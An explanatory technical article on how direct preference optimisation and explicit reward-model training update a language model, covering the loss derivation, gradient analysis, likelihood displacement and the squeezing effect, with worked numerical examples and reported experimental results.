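# Direct preference optimisation compared with reward-model training: how the updates work and whether they concentrate on a few features

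## How a reward model and DPO each learn from preference pairs

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses in which a judge has marked one as better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers use the pairs to train a second network, the reward model, which scores responses, and then train the language model to write responses that score well. In DPO, they train the language model directly on the pairs, and a response's score depends on how much more probable the language model makes it than a frozen earlier copy of the model does.

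Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and found it at least as good as RLHF at summarising, single-turn dialogue and controlling sentiment. Lambert writes in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, that DPO did not spread more widely until October 2023 because people first had to find suitable data and settings, in particular very low learning rates. DPO has stayed in use since. *Jais 2* (2026), the technical report on a family of Arabic-centred models, describes a DPO stage with more than 200,000 pairs and lists Qwen 3, Llama 4 and Phi-4 among earlier models trained with DPO.

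Researchers disagree about what a model learns from DPO. Some argue that a small number of preference pairs, parameters or internal directions account for most of the change in the model. Researchers also disagree about whether a reward model trained on the same pairs would rely on different properties of the text. Both disputes depend on how DPO and reward-model training work. The two procedures use the same data and loss function.

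### Preference pairs and the explicit reward model

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$ and two responses to it, one chosen ($y_c$) and one rejected ($y_r$). In the original recipe, the model about to be trained generates both responses, and people compare them. Developers often reuse public datasets instead, where the responses may come from other models and the judge may also be a model. The label records which response won but not by how much.

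To get from comparisons to scores, both methods usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It supposes that every response has a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and that the probability of preferring one response to another depends on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

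Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Adding the same amount to both scores leaves the probability unchanged, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of the scores for a prompt. The derivation of DPO depends on this property.

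An explicit reward model is a network that computes such a score. Developers usually start from a language model that has already had supervised fine-tuning, meaning training on good example responses, and add one linear layer on top. In the notation of Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, the network turns the prompt and response into a vector of numbers $h_{x,y}$, its hidden representation, and the score is the inner product of that vector with a learned vector $u$. Training minimises the average over pairs of

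$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley–Terry model assigns to the observed judgement, so minimising it is maximum-likelihood fitting. The difference inside the brackets is the margin. The loss is 0.69 when the margin is zero and approaches zero as the margin increases. When the margin is large and negative, meaning the model strongly favours the rejected response, the loss grows roughly in proportion to the margin's size.

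A reward model only scores text. RLHF therefore has a further stage, in which developers train the language model, now called the policy, to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the responses that the policy $\pi$ writes. The second penalises the policy for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from which the policy started. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the log of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's, averaged over the policy's own responses. The constant beta sets how strong the penalty is. Without it, the policy could drift towards unusual text that the reward model scores unreliably, or produce only a few high-scoring answers.

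Developers cannot simply differentiate this objective, because the responses are discrete text that the policy has to generate. They usually optimise it with a reinforcement-learning algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation, which samples fresh responses throughout training. In *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024) count four models in memory at once for this stage, compared with two for DPO.

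### From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues start from the observation that the RLHF objective has an exact solution on paper. The algebra, which Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, writes out line by line, begins by moving the KL penalty inside the average. The quantity to maximise is then the average of $r(x,y) - \beta \log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the policy's responses. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximum into a minimum. Since $r/\beta$ is the logarithm of $e^{r/\beta}$, the two terms merge, and the task becomes to minimise the average of

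$$\log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}$$

This looks like a KL divergence between the policy and the expression in the denominator. It would be one if the denominator summed to 1 over all possible responses, which in general it does not. The remedy is to divide the denominator by its own sum,

$$Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

and to subtract $\log Z(x)$ to keep the books balanced. No choice of policy affects $Z(x)$, so only the KL divergence is left to minimise. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when its two distributions coincide (Gibbs' inequality). The best policy is therefore the normalised denominator:

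$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an exponential tilt of the reference model, which multiplies each response's old probability by a factor that grows with its reward. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, equally likely under the reference model, with rewards 1 and 0 and beta equal to 1. The factors are 2.72 and 1, their sum weighted by the reference probabilities is $Z = 1.86$, and the best policy gives the two responses probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. For a real language model, the sum runs over every text the model could write, so nobody can compute $Z(x)$ or use the formula directly to build the policy.

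It becomes useful when one solves it for the reward. Taking logarithms of both sides and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The reward is beta times a log-ratio, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In the toy case, the log-ratios are 0.38 and −0.62 and the prompt term is $\log Z = 0.62$, so adding it recovers the rewards 1 and 0. Leaving it out lowers both rewards by 0.62, so their difference is still 1.

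The Bradley–Terry probability depends only on the difference between the two responses' rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so when we substitute the new expression for each reward, the two $\beta \log Z(x)$ terms cancel. This removes the intractable sum and leaves a formula for the probability of a human judgement in terms of two language models.

So far $\pi^*$ has been the ideal policy for some given reward. DPO applies the relation in the other direction. It takes the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, and treats its log-ratio to the reference model as a reward already. This is the implicit reward:

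$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Write $\ell_\theta(y)$ and $\ell_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ for the log-probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to a response $y$ to the prompt, so that the log-ratio is their difference. Putting the implicit reward into the same loss that trains an explicit reward model then gives the DPO loss for one pair:

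$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[\ell_\theta(y_c) - \ell_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c)\big] - \beta\big[\ell_\theta(y_r) - \ell_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r)\big]\Big)$$

DPO is thus a form of logistic classification whose score comes from a policy, and *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) analyses it as such. Whether DPO produces the same policy as the two-stage route depends on further conditions on the data and the model.

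The DPO loss takes about four lines of code. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word), and the log-probability of a response is the sum of the logs of its token probabilities. The program computes this sum for both responses under the model being trained and the reference model, subtracts, multiplies by beta and applies the logistic loss. The model generates no new text during training. Because the reference model never changes, a developer can compute its log-probabilities once for the dataset and store them, as Lambert points out.

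The gradient shows what a training step does. Write $m$ for the margin, here the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(m)$ with respect to $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$. The reference model is frozen, so its terms drop out when one differentiates the margin itself, and the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma(-m)\, \big[\nabla_\theta\, \ell_\theta(y_c) - \nabla_\theta\, \ell_\theta(y_r)\big]$$

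The bracket is the direction in parameter space that would make the chosen response more probable, minus the direction that would make the rejected response more probable. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ in front of it is the pair weight, which lies between 0 and 1 and is large when the policy's implicit rewards rank the rejected response above the chosen one. The policy and reference model are normally identical when training begins, so every pair starts with a margin of zero and, as *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) notes, a weight of one half. A pair's weight then falls as its margin grows. Rafailov and colleagues report that training without this weighting could cause the model's text to degenerate.

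### One pair, worked through

Suppose a pair has the log-probabilities below partway through training. Beta is 0.1, the value *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) also uses, citing the recommendation of Rafailov and colleagues.

| Response | Reference log-probability | Policy log-probability | Log-ratio | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −40 | −38 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Rejected | −42 | −45 | −3 | −0.3 |

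The policy makes the chosen response about seven times as probable as the reference model does ($e^2$), and the rejected response about one-twentieth as probable ($e^{-3}$ is 0.05). Multiplying the log-ratios by beta gives implicit rewards of 0.2 and −0.3. The margin is 0.5, so the Bradley–Terry probability that a judge prefers the chosen response is $\sigma(0.5)$, or 0.62. The loss is $-\log 0.62$, about 0.47, down from 0.69 at the start. The pair weight is $\sigma(-0.5)$, about 0.38, down from 0.50. The chosen response gained probability here, but the loss would be the same if both responses had lost probability and the margin were still 0.5.

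These rewards are small even though the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one have risen by a factor of about 150, so the pair still has three quarters of its initial weight. For the weight to fall to 0.1, the margin must reach 2.2, which at this beta requires a gap of 22 between the two log-ratios. With beta at 0.5, a gap of 4.4 would be enough. A small beta therefore lets a pair keep moving the policy for longer. In this way beta, which sets the strength of the KL penalty in RLHF, also controls how far DPO moves the policy from the reference model.

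Now take an explicit reward model that gives the same two responses scores of 0.2 and −0.3. Its margin is 0.5, its loss 0.47 and its pair weight 0.38. A small rise in the chosen score would lower the loss at a rate of 0.38 in either case, and a small rise in the rejected score would increase it at the same rate. For any scoring function $r_\theta$, explicit or implicit, the gradient is

$$-\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y_c) - \nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y_r)\big]$$

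The two methods differ only in $\nabla_\theta r_\theta$, which describes how a score changes with the parameters. In the explicit model, the score is an inner product, so one step moves the vector $u$ by an amount proportional to 0.38 times the difference between the two hidden representations. The step also adjusts the network underneath so that those representations score further apart. In DPO, the score is a sum over tokens, where each term is the log-probability of a token given everything before it. A step changes the probabilities the model assigns to those tokens in those positions. Razin and colleagues also attribute the difference to how the reward is computed, since the data, loss and starting language model can all be identical.

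A DPO step immediately changes what the language model is likely to write, while a step on an explicit reward model changes the scores that a later reinforcement-learning stage will use.

### Four things an update could concentrate on

The claim that DPO changes only a few features of a model can mean several things. The update could be concentrated in a few preference pairs, parameters, directions in the model's internal activations, or concepts that a person could name. An update concentrated in one of these senses need not be concentrated in another. For example, the gradient from a single pair may affect every parameter in the network. A model may also learn just one concept from a dataset in which all pairs carry equal weight, if the longer answer was preferred in every pair.

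For pairs, the natural quantity to measure is the pair weight. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, add up each pair's weight over training and compute the share of the total held by the top tenth of pairs. If the weight were spread evenly, that share would be 10 per cent. The accumulated weight is a sensible measure of a pair's influence as long as the pair's gradient keeps roughly the same direction throughout training, because the total update is then the sum of the pairs' gradients, each multiplied by its accumulated weight.

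For parameters, Sasaki and Sato compute a pair's gradient feature vector, which is the gradient of its margin with respect to every parameter at the start of training, and count the fraction of entries close to zero. This measures the pair's initial gradient, which may show a different pattern from the actual change in the parameters between the start and end of training.

Activations are the numbers a network computes between input and output. At each layer they form a vector, and a direction in that space can correspond to some property of the output. *D-STEER* (Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) argues that DPO acts as a steering vector, a fixed direction added to the activations. *MetaSteer* (2026) approximates the activation vector after DPO as the old vector plus a multiple of one shared direction. Concentration in this sense can be measured by recording the activations on the same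 text before and after training and computing how much of the difference one or a few directions can account for.

Concepts are harder to count because someone first has to list them. Bhalla and colleagues get their list from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). They measure how active each SAE feature is on the chosen and rejected responses, take the difference, and look for groups of features that differ systematically across many pairs.

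An SAE is a small network that researchers train separately on the activations of a language model. Its encoder turns an activation vector $h$ into a much longer list of numbers $z$, and its decoder tries to rebuild $h$ from that list as $\hat h = b + Dz$, where each column of the matrix $D$ is a direction in activation space and $b$ is a constant offset. A common training loss is

$$\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda\, \Omega(z)$$

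The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty, scaled by $\lambda$, that grows with the amount of activity in $z$. Instead of the penalty, some designs keep only the $K$ largest entries of $z$. Either way, nearly all entries of $z$ are zero for any one input, so the SAE must rebuild each activation vector from a few directions out of many thousands.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, explain this by noting that a collection of texts covers many concepts, but any one passage contains few. They distinguish a feature, which is one entry of $z$ and therefore a number, from a concept, which is a quality, put into words, that a text has or lacks. Researchers link the two in a later step, typically by showing a language model some texts on which the feature is strongly active and some on which it is not, and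 asking what the first group has in common. They can then test the proposed label by checking whether it predicts the feature's activity on other texts.

SAEs suit this purpose because they don't require anyone to name the concepts in advance, and someone auditing a preference dataset often does not know what to look for. They do less well when the concept is already known. Peng and colleagues cite a comparison on 113 classification tasks in which classifiers built on SAE features did no better than ones built on the model's raw activations.

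The number of features an update appears to involve also depends on the SAE. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes splitting, where one concept spreads over several features, and absorption, where a specialised feature takes over part of a broader one. Splitting could make a change in one concept look like a change in ten, which is why Bhalla and colleagues group features that tend to be active together before they compare responses. Because of absorption, a feature can be inactive even when its concept is present.

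Lamsiyah and colleagues add that a model does not necessarily use a well-labelled feature in its own computation. In one counterexample they discuss, researchers edited activations along a direction correlated with a concept, and the model's answer changed as predicted, but through a pathway that had been dormant before the edit. This matters a good deal for any claim that DPO has altered a particular mechanism. It matters less for comparing chosen with rejected responses, because a feature then only has to detect a property of the text.

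A model can also be described in units other than SAE features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that individual neurons in a model's feed-forward layers give as sparse a description as SAE features do. The number of features that DPO changes therefore depends on the units chosen.

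## What a DPO update raises and lowers

A DPO step on a pair widens the gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, often by lowering both but lowering the rejected one more. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement. Over a training run, the loss and the average log-probability of the chosen responses both fall. Since a model's probabilities sum to one, the probability that the chosen and rejected responses lose must go to other responses, and the preference data contains no judgement of those.

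### One step on one pair

Write $g_c$ and $g_r$ for the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities with respect to the model's parameters. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ adds $C(g_c - g_r)$ to the parameters, where $C = \eta\beta\,\sigma(-m)$ contains the pair weight. If the step is small, each log-probability changes by roughly the inner product of its own gradient with that vector:

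$$\Delta \ell_\theta(y_c) \approx C\big(\|g_c\|^2 - \langle g_c, g_r\rangle\big), \qquad \Delta \ell_\theta(y_r) \approx C\big(\langle g_c, g_r\rangle - \|g_r\|^2\big)$$

*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) calls this gradient entanglement, because the change in each response's log-probability depends on the other response's gradient. The inner product of the two gradients is large when the same parameter changes would raise both log-probabilities. The chosen response becomes less probable when this inner product exceeds the squared norm of the chosen response's gradient.

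Suppose the squared norms are 4 for the chosen response and 9 for the rejected one, and the inner product is 5. In units of $C$, the chosen log-probability changes by 4 − 5 = −1 and the rejected one by 5 − 9 = −4. Both log-probabilities fall, but the gap between them grows by 3. If the inner product is 3 instead, the chosen log-probability rises by 1 and the rejected one falls by 6. If we swap the norms and keep the inner product at 5, both rise, the chosen by 4 and the rejected by 1. This last outcome is a problem in safety training if the goal is to make the rejected response rare.

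In a small step on a single pair, the gap between the two log-probabilities cannot shrink, because subtracting the rejected response's change from the chosen response's gives $C\|g_c - g_r\|^2$, which is never negative. *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs* (Jian, Yang and colleagues, 2025) states a similar guarantee for probabilities, but the numbers above contradict it. If the chosen response starts out ten times as probable as the rejected one, a one-unit fall in its log-probability lowers its probability by more than a four-unit fall lowers the rejected one's.

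The pair weight enters only through $C$, so it affects how far a pair moves the model but not whether either response becomes more or less likely. At a margin of −2, where the policy still ranks the pair wrongly, the weight is 0.88. At a margin of 2 it is 0.12, so with gradients of similar size, the wrongly ranked pair contributes about seven times as much to the update. A batch update sums the contributions of many pairs, and as the policy ranks more of them correctly, the remaining pairs account for a growing share. The gradients from the other pairs also affect each pair's responses, so the guarantee about the gap does not extend to every pair in a batch.

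Jian and colleagues tracked these quantities while training Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small open model. The chosen response's term, squared norm minus inner product, began positive and later turned negative. As the formula predicts, the chosen response's log-probability rose slowly and then fell. The rejected response's term stayed negative. Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts with paired summaries, and found that both log-probabilities tended to fall under DPO. They also report that the rejected response's gradient often has the larger norm, which is when both log-probabilities can fall.

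### How the gradient splits over tokens

A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so its gradient is the sum of their gradients. At each position the model computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. The derivative of a token's log-probability is $1-p$ with respect to its own logit, where $p$ is its current probability, and $-p_i$ with respect to the logit of any other token $i$. The gradient with respect to the logits is therefore small for a token that the model already expects.

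In one pair that Yuan and colleagues constructed, the chosen response is "It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement" and the rejected one has "negative" in place of "positive". The words "It has a" follow the same text in both responses, so their gradients are identical and cancel in $g_c - g_r$. The context is still the same at the next word, so the $-p_i$ terms cancel there too, leaving a gradient difference of +1 on the logit of "positive" and −1 on the logit of "negative".

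After the word where the two responses differ, their contexts also differ, so the gradients no longer cancel exactly, even on the words they share. Suppose the model gives "sentiment" a probability of 0.9 after "positive" and 0.8 after "negative". The chosen response then pushes the logit of "sentiment" up by 0.1, and the rejected response pushes it down by 0.2. Because the two contexts are so alike, each push largely carries over to the other. If it carried over completely, the net push would be −0.1 in both, and "sentiment" would become less probable in the chosen response as well. Each further shared word can reduce the chosen response's probability in the same way.

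Yuan and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified model with freely adjustable output distributions. The chosen response's token probabilities do not change before the differing token, rise at that token and fall after it. The proof assumes that the later shared words are at least as probable after the chosen wording as after the rejected wording. Under the opposite assumption, those words would become more probable. A long shared opening also makes $g_c$ and $g_r$ more similar, but it adds equally to the inner product and the squared norm, so it does not move the update closer to displacement.

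Yuan and colleagues then trained GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets, using several response formats. The chosen log-probability rose when the responses were single words, fell when they shared a short ending, and fell further when the shared ending was long. The gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, while those for some of the identical words had a cosine similarity close to 1. The theory correctly predicted that shared endings would push the chosen log-probability down, but its first-order condition did not predict when the fall would begin. In the formats with shared endings, the chosen response lost probability even though the inner product had not passed the threshold. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the approximation is too loose.

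### The squeezing effect

The $-p_i$ terms also affect outputs that appear in neither response. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2025) found that when training pushes one output down, most of the lost probability goes to whichever other output was already the most likely. They call this the squeezing effect, and it follows from the softmax alone.

Let a model choose among outputs with probabilities $p_i$, and let one step of size $\eta$ on the logits lower the log-probability of output $r$. The logit of $r$ changes by $-\eta(1-p_r)$, and every other logit rises by $\eta p_i$. The new probability of any other output is therefore

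$$p_i' = \frac{p_i\, e^{\eta p_i}}{p_r\, e^{-\eta(1-p_r)} + \sum_{j\neq r} p_j\, e^{\eta p_j}}$$

The factor $e^{\eta p_i}$ is largest for the output that was initially most probable. All outputs share the same denominator, so one with a small factor can end up less probable than it started. For small steps, output $i$ becomes more probable only if $p_i$ exceeds $\sum_{j\neq r} p_j^2 - p_r(1-p_r)$.

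The table applies one step with $\eta = 1$ to four outputs, pushing down either the least likely one or the most likely one.

| Output | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

Pushing down D also lowers the probabilities of B and C. Only A gains, because only A exceeds the threshold, which is 0.375 here. When the step pushes down A instead, the threshold is negative, so B, C and D all gain. Squeezing is therefore strongest when the rejected output was already unlikely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026), one of several recent papers that propose a remedy, calls the especially heavy losses in low-probability regions valley collapse. Other training methods that push outputs down have the same property. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) derives the same proportionality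 for GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm.

DPO also pushes the chosen response up. At the first token where the two responses differ, both pushes act in the same context, so the $p_i$ terms cancel and the logits of tokens other than the chosen and rejected ones get no direct push. Squeezing arises later in the sequence, in contexts that only the rejected response reaches, and spreads from there to other responses. Ren and Sutherland write the effect of a training example on any other text as a product of three factors, which Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, calls the prediction gap, similarity and normalisation. The prediction gap is the distance between the model's output and the training target, similarity measures how far a change made for one text carries over to another, and normalisation comes from the softmax.

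To see whether this happens in language models, Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and two smaller Qwen1.5 models on 5,000 pairs. The pairs came from Anthropic-HH, where people compared dialogue responses, or from UltraFeedback, where a language model judged the responses. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the log-probabilities of the two responses and of several texts absent from training, including ChatGPT's rewordings of the responses. Both responses and their rewordings became less probable. The chosen response fell more slowly than its rewordings, while the rejected response fell faster than its own.

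DPO raised the probability of the model's top-ranked tokens. At each position of the chosen response, Ren and Sutherland took the token to which the model gave the highest probability. The average log-probability of these sequences rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs (passes through the data). Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses had raised it only from −130 to −90. Each prediction is conditioned on the chosen response up to that point, so the measurement shows that the next-token distributions became more sharply peaked, but it does not identify a complete response that the model is now most likely to produce. Ren and Sutherland suggest that such peaks could explain why models start to repeat phrases after long DPO training.

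### When the opposite answer gains

Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, for example because they mean the same, and catastrophic if they are much worse. Their simplest experiment trained on one prompt at a time, with one-token responses. The prompts came from the Persona dataset, which asks a model whether it agrees with a statement. They first fine-tuned each model on the chosen tokens for one epoch and then ran DPO, repeating this for ten randomly selected prompts. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over the ten runs.

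| Model | Chosen over rejected | Chosen probability | Some tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | variants of Yes |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | variants of Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | variants of Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

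Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" made "Yes" more likely. Models without the initial fine-tuning behaved similarly, as did models trained with IPO, a related method that uses a squared loss.

Their explanation lies in how a model computes logits. The logit of a token is the inner product of the hidden representation $h$ with the token's vector $w$. A DPO step moves $h$ in the direction $w_c - w_r$, so the logit of any token $z$ changes in proportion to $\langle w_z, w_c - w_r\rangle$. In an invented example, the chosen token "No" has the vector (2, −1), the rejected token "Never" has (1, −2), and "Yes" has (2, 1). Moving $h$ by $w_c - w_r$, which is (1, 1), raises the logit of "No" by 1 and that of "Yes" by 3, and lowers that of "Never" by 1. If "No" began with a probability of 0.90, "Yes" with 0.08 and "Never" with 0.02, the probability-weighted average logit rises by 1.12, and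 "No" loses probability because its logit rises by less than that.

Yuan and colleagues, by contrast, prove that the chosen response's probability always rises when responses are single tokens. They hold $h$ fixed, train only the token vectors, and assume that the model starts by giving equal probability to some number of tokens. Razin and colleagues let both $h$ and the vectors change, as full fine-tuning does, so their setting is closer to practice. Still, the single-word result with GPT-2 shows that the chosen token's probability does not always fall.

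For longer responses the hidden representations at all positions matter. Writing $H_c$ and $H_r$ for their sums over the positions of each response, Razin and colleagues define the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) of a pair as

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_c, H_r\rangle - \|H_c\|^2$$

This has the form of the displacement condition, with hidden representations in place of gradients. Computing the score requires only one run of the model over the data. Razin and colleagues took sets of 512 pairs at five levels of the score and trained on each set separately. On UltraFeedback, the chosen responses lost more probability in sets with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring sets. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one response into the other, did not predict whether the chosen responses would lose or gain probability. In high-scoring pairs the rejected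 response was often longer, partly because the sums in the score grow with length.

The most serious result is that DPO training meant to make models refuse more unsafe requests made them refuse fewer. Razin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most such requests. Each model wrote two answers to every unsafe prompt, and a judge model ranked refusals above other answers. On the training prompts, DPO lowered Gemma's refusal rate from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent and Llama's from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent, with similar falls on held-out prompts. For more than 70 per cent of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so much of the training lowered the probability of one refusal relative to another. Training only on pairs of two refusals reduced the refusal rate in the same way, and pairs of two non-refusals also reduced it.

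### Do rejected responses fall faster?

Another theoretical explanation for the problem is that DPO acts on the two responses at different speeds. Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*, differentiate the loss with respect to two ratios of policy to reference probability, $x_c$ for the chosen response and $x_r$ for the rejected one. The derivative with respect to $x_c$ is $x_r/x_c$ times as large as the derivative with respect to $x_r$. Once training has raised $x_c$ and lowered $x_r$, this factor is below 1 and keeps shrinking. Feng and colleagues conclude that DPO teaches a model to avoid bad responses faster than it teaches it to produce good ones, and that the outcome depends strongly on the model's starting probabilities.

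Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) reach the same conclusion in *3D-Properties* using raw probabilities. As the rejected probability approaches zero, the derivative of the loss with respect to it grows without limit, while the derivative with respect to the chosen probability shrinks to zero. They illustrate this with a small network that chooses among ten responses to four prompts. The chosen responses first gained probability and later lost it, and the two responses that never appeared in a pair gained. However, the network was trained on the same few pairs for up to 2,000 epochs, while a real DPO run often uses each pair once.

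The derivation has a gap because training changes probabilities only through the parameters. The derivative of a probability with respect to a parameter is that probability times the derivative of its logarithm. This factor cancels the division by a tiny probability that made the derivative of the loss large. The derivatives of the loss with respect to the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses are $-\beta\sigma(-m)$ and $+\beta\sigma(-m)$, which are equal in size however improbable the rejected response has become. If rejected responses do fall faster, the cause must lie in the gradients $g_c$ and $g_r$. One such cause is the factor $1-p$, which makes the push stronger on unlikely tokens.

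The same gap weakens Yan and colleagues' contrast between DPO and explicit reward models. They show that a reward model's loss has balanced derivatives and argue that it therefore avoids the problem. But they differentiate that loss with respect to scores and the DPO loss with respect to probabilities. The DPO loss's derivatives with respect to implicit rewards are just as balanced. They did find a practical difference on Baichuan2-33B, where the reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs improved more steadily than DPO's.

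A better-founded difference is that lowering both responses' scores equally in an explicit reward model has no effect, whereas lowering both log-probabilities under DPO changes the model's output. Yuan and colleagues note that the reward-model loss also leaves individual scores undetermined, but that the language model then learns from its own fresh samples. They do not settle what follows from this.

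### How response sampling changes the gradient

Preference data is on-policy if the model in training wrote the responses, and off-policy if they came from other models or from people. The softmax calculation gives a reason to expect on-policy data to work better. A response that the model has just written is usually fairly probable, so pushing it down spreads its probability more widely. The model tends to assign low probability to off-policy rejected responses already, and squeezing is strongest when such responses are pushed down further.

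Yan and colleagues tested the combinations on mathematics problems with the 13- and 33-billion-parameter Baichuan2 models. For the on-policy responses, GPT-4 picked the best of eight attempts by the model as the chosen response and the worst as the rejected one. The off-policy chosen responses were the dataset's solutions, and Qwen1.5-7B wrote the rejected ones. The table shows the percentage of test answers that GPT-4 gave full marks.

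| Chosen | Rejected | 13B | 33B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | Before DPO | 32.2 | 44.5 |
| On-policy | On-policy | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| Off-policy | On-policy | 32.9 | 44.2 |
| On-policy | Off-policy | 28.3 | 44.5 |
| Off-policy | Off-policy | 26.8 | 46.6 |

In the smaller model, the damage came from off-policy rejected responses, as the squeezing effect would suggest. The larger model's results fit that explanation less well, because fully off-policy data gave the second-best result and improved on the starting model. The sources also differ in quality and style, so it is hard to attribute the differences in results to probability alone. Yan and colleagues also report that the rejected responses' log-probabilities fell most slowly when both responses were on-policy.

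The update also depends on how often a response appears and which responses it is compared with. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) shows that a response gains probability if it wins more of its comparisons than the policy's implicit rewards predict. If a response wins 70 per cent of the time, its probability will rise if the predicted rate is 60 per cent and fall if it is 80. The change is larger for responses that occur more often, so adding good responses to the data strengthens the signal in their favour.

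This result leaves out how updating on one response affects others. In an experiment with a single pair, Kim and colleagues found that one step made the chosen response more likely, along with a response similar in meaning to it. The step made the rejected response less likely and barely changed the probability of unrelated text. With a whole batch of pairs, many chosen responses became less likely, which they attribute to similarities in meaning between responses. They recommend online DPO, which collects new responses in each round and uses the latest model as the new reference.

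In Razin and colleagues' experiments on refusing models, displacement occurred even though all the responses were on-policy. A model that refuses consistently will often produce two similar refusals, and similar pairs are the most prone to displacement. Sampling from the model can therefore reduce squeezing but still produce pairs whose gradients are badly entangled.

### Is displacement a fault?

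Kim and colleagues prove that if a policy minimises the DPO loss, multiplying the probabilities of all the responses in the data for a given prompt by the same constant, and giving the remaining probability to any other text, produces a policy that also minimises the loss. For example, probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01 for a pair of responses give the same loss as 0.002 and 0.001.

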